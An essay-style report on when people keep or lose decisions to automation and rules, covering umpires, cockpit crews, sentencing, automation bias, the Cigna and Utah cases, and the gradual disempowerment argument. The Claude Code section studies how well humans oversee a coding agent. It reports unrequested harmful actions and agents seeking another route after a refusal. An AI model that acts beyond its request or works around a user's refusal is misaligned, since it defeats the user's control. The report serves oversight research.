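Baseball differs from tennis in three ways. Wimbledon could stop paying 300 people whose only job was to call lines. A baseball game still needs an umpire behind the plate to rule on tags and foul balls, so automating ball and strike calls saves no salary. The strike zone was also harder to specify than a painted line, and MLB had to lower the automated zone after players complained that it was taller than the one they knew. Finally, players had four votes on the committee and umpires had one, while tennis's line judges had no comparable say.

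The players may have had reasons for their preference other than valuing human judgment. Some catchers earn their place partly by "framing", or catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike, and that skill would be useless if a machine called every pitch. Baseball's arrangement also may not last. Tennis used challenges for more than a decade before its big tournaments began to drop their line judges, so baseball may be at an earlier stage of the same process. However, baseball had already tried full automation in real games when it went back to umpires.

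### Airline cockpits

An airliner crossing the Atlantic in 1950 might have had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer who managed the engines and other systems, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the radio operator and the navigator unnecessary. The flight engineer's job lasted longer, and US rules required one on heavy airliners until 1965, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. Manufacturers then designed smaller jets such as the Boeing 737 for two pilots, but the pilots' union, ALPA, got some airlines to carry a third crew member anyway.

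The dispute came to a head in 1981 over a new generation of airliners that included the Boeing 757 and 767. A presidential task force concluded that a third crew member would not make them safer, and ALPA had agreed beforehand to accept its findings. Boeing had already started building some 767s with an engineer's station, and it refitted them for two pilots. By 1989 a new version of the 747 was also flying with two pilots.

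Manufacturers have since proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer on the idea, along with the airlines' association and two pilots' federations (Rouwhorst, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*). Some airlines support it, hoping that two pilots could handle long flights, which now carry three or four so that they can rest in turn.

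EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and concluded that equal safety could not currently be shown. Much of the problem is replacing the second pilot's monitoring of the first. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot has become incapacitated, and can pick up illogical inputs, sweating or a change in skin colour. The available sensors were less accurate, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

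Waking the second pilot doesn't solve this immediately. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and the trial procedure barred the woken pilot from making decisions for the first 15. Most participants in one experiment had difficulty following that rule, and a captain who wakes up to an engine failure is unlikely to wait. Healthy pilots also use the toilet about every two hours, but a pilot alone at the controls can't leave, and the planned rest periods lasted up to two and a half hours.

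None of this proves that single-pilot cruising would cause more accidents. In one experiment, crews whose rest period had been cut short handled an engine fire as well as other crews, although few pilots took part and the woken pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began. Manufacturers also hadn't supplied details of some planned systems, so nobody could test them. The decision depended on the burden of proof. A firm that applied the reviewer threshold would drop the second pilot once the expected savings exceeded the expected losses, whereas EASA asks for the same level of safety as before, however large the savings.

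The savings were uncertain as well. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let two pilots fly longer shifts, and they found no sign that regulators would. Without that change, airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training but could not cut crews from three pilots to two.

Pilots' unions made the proposal politically risky to support. Rouwhorst describes the topic as so sensitive that the research team avoided conferences and didn't open a social media account. The unions' influence on EASA can't be determined, because the technical gaps would have existed anyway. The unions also have jobs to protect. ALPA had made safety arguments for the third crew member too, but it lost that dispute when an independent panel disagreed.

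EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to remain at the research stage for some years. In the United States, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption in September 2026 that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, which affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation brought cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers into the pilots' campaign (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

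In *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), the pilots' union ALPA warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended, and EASA has not ruled them out. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpits", which would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to prove them first on flights with two pilots. If the equipment works, those flights will supply the evidence that was missing in 2025. Two-pilot crews may therefore help to justify flying with one, much as a loan officer's recorded overrides help to train the next version of the software.

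### Federal sentencing

American federal judges lost much of their control over sentences to a rule book in 1987 and regained it in 2005. Although a rule book is not a machine, the case is relevant because displacement includes a lasting shift of decisions to a fixed rule, and because such a rule raises the same conflict between consistency and attention to the individual case as automation does. It is also one of the few examples in which people regained a whole class of decisions, with enough data to see how they used them.

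Before 1987, a judge could often choose any sentence from probation to a high maximum. Congress wanted similar offenders to receive similar sentences, so it created a commission to write guidelines. A judge using them adds up points for the offense and finds the sentencing range in a table with 43 offense levels and six categories of criminal history. Robbery starts at level 20, and robbing a bank adds two levels. For a first offender, level 22 means 41 to 51 months in prison. Brandishing a gun adds five levels, which raises the range to 70 to 87 months. Judges could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

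The guidelines did make sentences somewhat more consistent. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges in the same courthouse. Like the bail studies, it relied on cases being assigned almost at random. The expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, just before the guidelines took effect to 11%, or 3.9 months, in the early years afterward.

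The Supreme Court gave federal judges more power over sentencing in *United States v. Booker* (2005), for a reason that had little to do with whether judges or the sentencing guidelines' tables chose better sentences. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a drug offence that carried at most 21 years and 10 months under the guidelines. The judge then found that Booker had handled far more cocaine than the jury had considered, and imposed 30 years. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because the guidelines were binding and the longer sentence depended on facts that no jury had found. It could have required juries to find those facts, but instead it made the guidelines advisory.

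Judges used the discretion that *Booker* gave them. Before the ruling, about seven in ten sentences fell within the guideline range, compared with fewer than half in the early 2020s. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges had doubled. Judges appointed after 2005, who had never worked under binding guidelines, followed them less closely than their longer-serving colleagues did. Scott (2010) had found a similar increase among judges in Boston. It is less clear whether racial gaps also grew. Yang found in a later study that they did, but Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, followed cases from arrest onwards and found no evidence of an increase.

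It is hard to justify giving a defendant a longer sentence because of which judge happened to be free, but a rule applied consistently can still be wrong. The guidelines followed Congress in treating one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio that the sentencing commission later criticised. Judges had to apply it until 2007, when the Supreme Court confirmed that they could reject it. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. In the data on disparity, a judge who rejected the old ratio counts as a source of variation, even if that judge was right.

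Binding guidelines also shifted much of the discretion over sentences from judges to prosecutors. Prosecutors choose the charges, and the charges determine much of the calculation. They make these choices out of public view and don't have to explain them.

### Do people value deciding for its own sake?

Ballplayers, pilots and judges all had practical reasons to want control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) removed such reasons experimentally to test whether people also value control for itself.

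In their experiment, one participant could choose a project or let a second participant choose it. Whoever chose also decided how much effort to put in, which determined the chance of success. The first participant named the lowest effort by the second at which they would hand over the choice. At that level of effort, keeping the choice and handing it over should be equally attractive. Each option amounts to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. Later, the researchers presented the same lotteries with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth.

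Suppose a participant values the lottery from keeping control at 60 and the one from delegating at 70. In the first part of the experiment, that participant was equally willing to keep control or delegate, so control itself must have been worth 10. The actual results were similar. On average, the delegation lotteries were worth about 17% more than the control lotteries. Most participants valued control, and its value was higher when more money was at stake.

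Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found a similar result with a simpler method in *The Control Premium*. Their participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. They bet on themselves in 65% of choices, although their own estimates of who would be right justified doing so in only 56%. On average, they gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

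These costs are real but limited. A person with a 17% premium would refuse to delegate for a 10% gain but accept for a 30% gain. If machines keep improving, a fixed premium delays the handover without preventing it. Both experiments involved handing control to another person, and people may feel differently about handing it to a machine.

Research on algorithms suggests that people are satisfied with a little control over them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people become reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person does. For *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked participants to predict students' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.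 Only about a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. About 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with roughly 70% when they could. It made little difference whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points. Someone who can move a forecast by only two points has almost no authority over it. So the wish for control may protect human judgment less than it seems to, because an employer could satisfy it with a small right to intervene. People also don't always resist algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people often gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than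 a person.

The experiments also differ from most workplaces because the participants who valued control could decide whether to give it up. A loan officer may value making decisions just as much, but the bank chooses who makes them. The officer's enjoyment affects the bank's finances only if the bank has to pay more to hire people for duller work.

### Conditions that favoured people

Where people kept decisions, rivals usually couldn't gain by automating first. No other league can take Major League Baseball's audience by calling strikes more accurately, and federal courts don't compete for defendants. Airlines do compete, but the rules require all of them to fly passenger jets with two pilots. The New York Stock Exchange had no such protection, because traders who wanted speed could send their orders elsewhere.

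A rule that binds everyone can create this protection where the market doesn't. A bank manager who wants to keep a human reviewer can do so if every other bank must too. But a body that can set such a rule may also use that power to limit human judgment. The ATP required electronic line calling at every tournament it governs, including those whose organisers might have preferred line judges, and Congress bound hundreds of judges to one sentencing table.

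Such a body's decisions depend on who has a say in them. Baseball players wanted umpires, had votes on the committee and were hard to replace. Tennis players also had influence, and the French federation expects them to use it against line judges. Pilots can refuse to fly, and passengers have an interest in a second pilot. The judges regained their discretion without a campaign, because defendants had a constitutional right that the old system violated.

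Cost also affects whether people keep decisions. Umpires and judges would have been working anyway, so leaving them the decision added little to the wage bill. Keeping 300 line judges was expensive. Keeping a third or fourth pilot on a long flight is expensive too, which is why the argument over cockpit crews continues.

These cases can't show how often people succeed, since they are on record largely because people succeeded. Most of the arrangements are easy to undo. Baseball's committee can vote again next year, and EASA plans to return to the question of crews by 2030. *Booker* is more secure because it rests on the Constitution, although Congress could still write binding guidelines that left the key facts to juries.

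The baker's bank meets few of these conditions. Its rivals can automate at any time, and an officer's time costs far more than a score. The baker would probably like to explain the roadworks to someone, but loan applicants don't sit on the committee that sets the cut-off. Unless a law requires every lender to have a person make the decision, her best hope is to find a bank that considers it profitable to have officers listen to applicants.

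## Does a person kept in the loop still exercise judgment?

Suppose a law did require every lender to have a person approve each loan decision. An officer would then receive the baker's file but might not judge it. Judging it takes attention and enough knowledge of lending to see what is wrong with the file. Working with a machine that is usually right can weaken both, though the evidence is stronger for attention than for knowledge.

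### Why checking decays

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a machine fails to flag and to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in the study watched a set of gauges during a simulated flight task, and some had a computer that announced important changes. The computer was usually reliable, but when it missed a change, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Both groups could see the same accurate gauges.

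People also miss things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a tool among other objects, much as a guard screens luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. So when a machine makes fewer errors, the person checking it may be more likely to miss those that remain.

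Some of this decline is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how often a machine errs and considers every error rate equally likely. After $n$ correct answers in a row, the reviewer should put the chance that the next answer is wrong at

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

If carefully reading an answer takes 20 seconds and saves ten minutes of repairs whenever it catches an error, it is worth the time only while the chance of catching one is above one in 30. The reviewer's estimate of that chance falls to one in 30 after 28 correct answers, and from then on the reviewer does better to skim.

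But those 28 answers provide very little evidence about rare disasters. If a machine causes a disaster once in a thousand steps, the first 28 steps have a 97% chance of including none. And if a disaster wastes 80 hours of work, spending 20 seconds reading a step is worthwhile even when its chance of disaster is one in 14,000. A reviewer who has started to skim is therefore making a serious mistake, and nothing in their experience so far would reveal it.

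The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, and that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for the work.

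A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Comparing how users respond to commands and to plans is more informative. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, which users can judge because they know what they want. A permission request concerns a single command and interrupts the work, perhaps for the hundredth time that day. Users apparently keep judging what the agent should do after they stop judging individual commands.

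That would be a sensible division of labour if agents always kept to their plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. This shortcut fails whenever the agent departs from the plan.

To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well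 throughout.

Adding a person to the automated check would hardly have helped. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught only 6, which suggests that people mostly noticed dangers that the software also detected.

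The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command destroyed the code, so they may have been more careless than programmers at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the study. Without that number, we can't tell how useful the check was, because a check could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking all commands.

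Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use automated approval submit about 25% more pull requests.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users chose which kind of approval to use, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The results also depend on an AI model's grading of the harm.

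Many users had already stopped reviewing permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some time either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Without an automated check, these users would often have let the agent's commands run unchecked.

Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back, and the company still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice depends on people reviewing more carefully when they choose to than when a program keeps prompting them, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The 13.6% figure mainly measures whether people were looking, so it provides little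 evidence of how well a programmer would judge a command after reading it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

A user who stops approving individual steps may still be supervising the agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

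Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise takes these data to indicate that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. On this view, experienced users have moved from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they monitor the agent and intervene when needed. Given how few dangerous commands the testers caught, experienced users may have lost very little by this change.

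The same figures are also compatible with people giving up on oversight. Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic sorted a large sample by cause, 32% supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns. They may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and those would need more interruptions even if users were no more vigilant.

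People may approve more of an agent's actions without trusting it more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, participants described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Refusing a command doesn't always stop the task either, because agents typically look for another way to do it. A user who objects to the task itself may have to refuse several times.

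Researchers can tell whether users are supervising a system or just deferring to it by measuring how many serious errors each kind of user catches. Anthropic's August experiment did this for people who approve each step. A similar experiment for people who supervise by interrupting would put a dangerous action in the middle of a long run and record who stopped it in time.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer platform were irreversible. That is reassuring for people who supervise agents by interrupting them, but prior approval matters most for those irreversible actions. Almost half of the activity on the platform was software engineering, where people can test the product before they release it, which they cannot do with a decision to refuse a loan.

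The agent also influences when the person gets involved. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful if the agent is good at recognising its own uncertainty, but a user who relies on them sees only the problems the agent raises, and could answer every question carefully and still miss the most important error.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares keeping a person in the loop to the imperial Chinese court, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on others to choose what they read. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually had more power than the chancellor. Unlike the eunuchs, a coding agent doesn't have to want power for this to happen. The example illustrates how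 real authority can move to whoever selects the information, but it can't show how often AI has that effect.

### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

The programmers had the chance to read the commands they approved. Former employees of the American health insurer Cigna say that doctors there refused claims without seeing the patients' files.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying a small claim was therefore often cheaper than disputing it. Cigna's PxDx system removed most of that cost. Software checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it, and doctors signed refusals of the mismatched claims in batches.

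Company records showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 75 doctors over the two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February.

If the former employees are right, concentrating harder would not have helped the doctors, because the system gave them nothing to judge. Their signatures would have made the refusals look like medical decisions, while whoever wrote the list had the real authority. Cigna called the claim that its doctors refused cases without examining them "incorrect". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because reviews take place after treatment.

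Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to cover it because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Most patients would probably have paid a bill of that size, and as with the false benefit debts in Australia, an uncontested mistake saved the organisation money.

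In 2025, a federal judge allowed part of a class action against Cigna to proceed because the company itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, so the court has yet to decide whether Cigna broke the law.

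### Planned withdrawal in Utah

Utah is openly reducing doctors' review of some prescriptions in stages. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. The software uses photographs and answers to set questions, and can choose only from a list of approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages.

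| Stage | What the software may do | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Propose a prescription | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Issue prescriptions by itself | Prescriptions already issued, every day |
| Remainder of the year | Issue prescriptions by itself | A sample, every week |

At Cigna, doctors kept signing off after they had stopped reviewing. In Utah, the physician's main job is to produce evidence about whether the software still needs a physician, and that evidence is limited at first. If reviewers find no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate a set of 100 would contain none about one time in 20. For mild acne, that may be an acceptable risk when moving to a second stage with daily checks.

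We can be less sure that reviewers would notice the mistakes. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses software to renew prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000 before review moves to monthly samples.

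But automation bias can raise agreement. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision before forming their own. If physicians catch half of the errors, software that errs in 4% of cases will reach 98% agreement. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, software that errs in 10% of cases will reach 98.6% and pass Legion's first stage. Physicians who know they are testing a new system are probably much more careful than those testers were. Still, it would be safer to have them choose a treatment before they see the software's choice.

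In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the pilot was safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer about current patients, but a less convincing one to the board's concern that the software would come to authorise renewals without enough oversight, because the later stages remove that review. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot.

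Utah's arrangement has safeguards that Cigna's lacked. The state can see when physicians and the software disagree, and can change or cancel a pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm the software causes. This should give the company a reason to keep paying for review if it proves necessary.

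### Personal decisions

People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner do so by choice and are free to ignore its answer, but they can still hand over the judgment to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations.

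The researchers looked for the risks that a conversation would give a person false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Displacement as defined here is closest to the last two. In the clearest cases, users repeatedly asked what to do or say, then sent messages to partners or relatives exactly as the chatbot had written them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

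These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had actually adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted in ways their own values didn't support in 0.018%. Some users who had sent a message written by the chatbot later told it that they regretted sending it or that "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, since many people who regret a message won't return to say so.

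The classifications are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. But the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and a single conversation may not reveal what a person values or whom else they asked. Someone who requests a script for a difficult phone call may have thought about the decision for months.

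Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference as harmful, since people also defer to doctors. But they found that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than usual. Companies that train chatbots to earn good ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over more of their judgment, though the ratings may also reflect a real wish for someone else to decide.

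### What happens to skill

Even an attentive reviewer needs to know what a mistake looks like. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can leave people with the work they are least prepared to do. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator to do the rest and watch for failures. Engineers install the automatic system because it controls the plant better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where little happens.

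Operators lose skill while the automatic system runs the plant. Manual control takes practice, and so does knowing how the plant behaves. When the automatic system fails, the plant is probably in an unusual state, so the operator needs more skill than usual after having had little practice. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned by running it manually, which their successors will never have done. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

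*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) tests the argument fairly directly. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. The study was too small to show how common the problem is, but it suggests that judgment fades sooner than the physical skill.

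#### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence from medicine is the study of bowel examinations that Margondai and colleagues discuss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during an examination, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only the unassisted examinations, from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

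The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

Deskilling is only one possible explanation. Critics pointed to differences between the patients, and the workload also rose. The centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered detection in the second period. That could be deskilling, if it also affected examinations done with AI, but a heavier workload or healthier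 patients would have the same effect.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less thoroughly because they had grown used to the AI pointing them out. In that case the problem is attention again, and it might disappear after a few weeks without the AI. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then take the AI away and measure how they performed and whether they recovered.

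#### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning a skill, as opposed to losing one. In it, 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored an average of 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

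How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas did well on the quiz, while those who had it write the code did badly. But participants chose how to use it, so stronger programmers may have asked more questions. The quiz also came right after a short session, so it doesn't measure what people would learn over a year. The result supports Bainbridge's concern about successors more than the idea that experts forget.

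#### Accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a longer period in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. An accounting firm had used software for years to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over its useful life, so a €12,000 machine that lasts five years might count as an expense of €2,400 a year, with adjustments if the client sells it early. The software did these calculations automatically. When the firm stopped using it, accountants discovered they no longer fully understood work they were still responsible for.

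The researchers used interviews at the firm to reconstruct how this had happened. As people relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to keep up their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully, each of which made them more dependent on the software. The loss could go unnoticed while the software worked, because the accounts were still correct.

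This is a detailed explanation of a single case, with no measurements of the accountants' skill before or after. Interviewees may have overestimated their former expertise. Staff who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the calculations, in which case the firm lost knowledge without anyone forgetting it.

In an earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila and three co-authors described how the accountants recovered by finding workarounds and relearning what they needed. The accountants could relearn it because fixed-asset accounting follows written rules and a late calculation seldom does lasting damage. A pilot taking over from a failed automatic system doesn't have time to relearn how to track the aircraft's position.

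## Could many separate delegations add up to a loss that cannot be reversed?

If the accounting firm's staff had failed to relearn their calculations, the firm could have hired accountants from elsewhere who could still do them. That option disappears when every firm delegates the same work. When one bank stops using loan officers, the baker can take her accounts to another bank. Once every bank has stopped, she has nobody to tell about the roadworks, and the banks have nobody to train new officers. Each bank's choice may have been reasonable and easy to undo when it was made.

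*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose influence even if no AI tries to seize power, and that in the extreme case this loss could lead to human extinction.

### The argument step by step

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, restates the argument as a series of claims. Some describe the present and others are forecasts.

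1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests. This is an observation, and it has terrible exceptions, such as wars. But people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived.
2. They do so partly because they need people's work and thought. History gives this some support, though voting and consumer spending also matter, and it is hard to separate their effects.
3. AI will do most of that work and thinking better or more cheaply. This is a forecast.
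4. Competition penalises those who hold back. This has happened in some markets, such as stock trading. That it will happen to governments is a forecast.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Rich companies already influence governments, but how strong such effects would become is a forecast.
6. People eventually become unable to regain their influence. This is also a forecast.

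The answer depends largely on whether being needed protects people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free, educated people who owned property made those states richer. A state that could get the same growth and military strength from machines would lose that reason to educate people or listen to them.

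Being needed is clearly not enough by itself. Duvenaud mentions North Korea as a place where people have almost no say, yet its government depends on their labour. Being needed doesn't seem strictly necessary either. Retired people do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Duvenaud could answer that pensioners live in societies whose workers expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody knows how long pensioners' votes would count if there were no workers.

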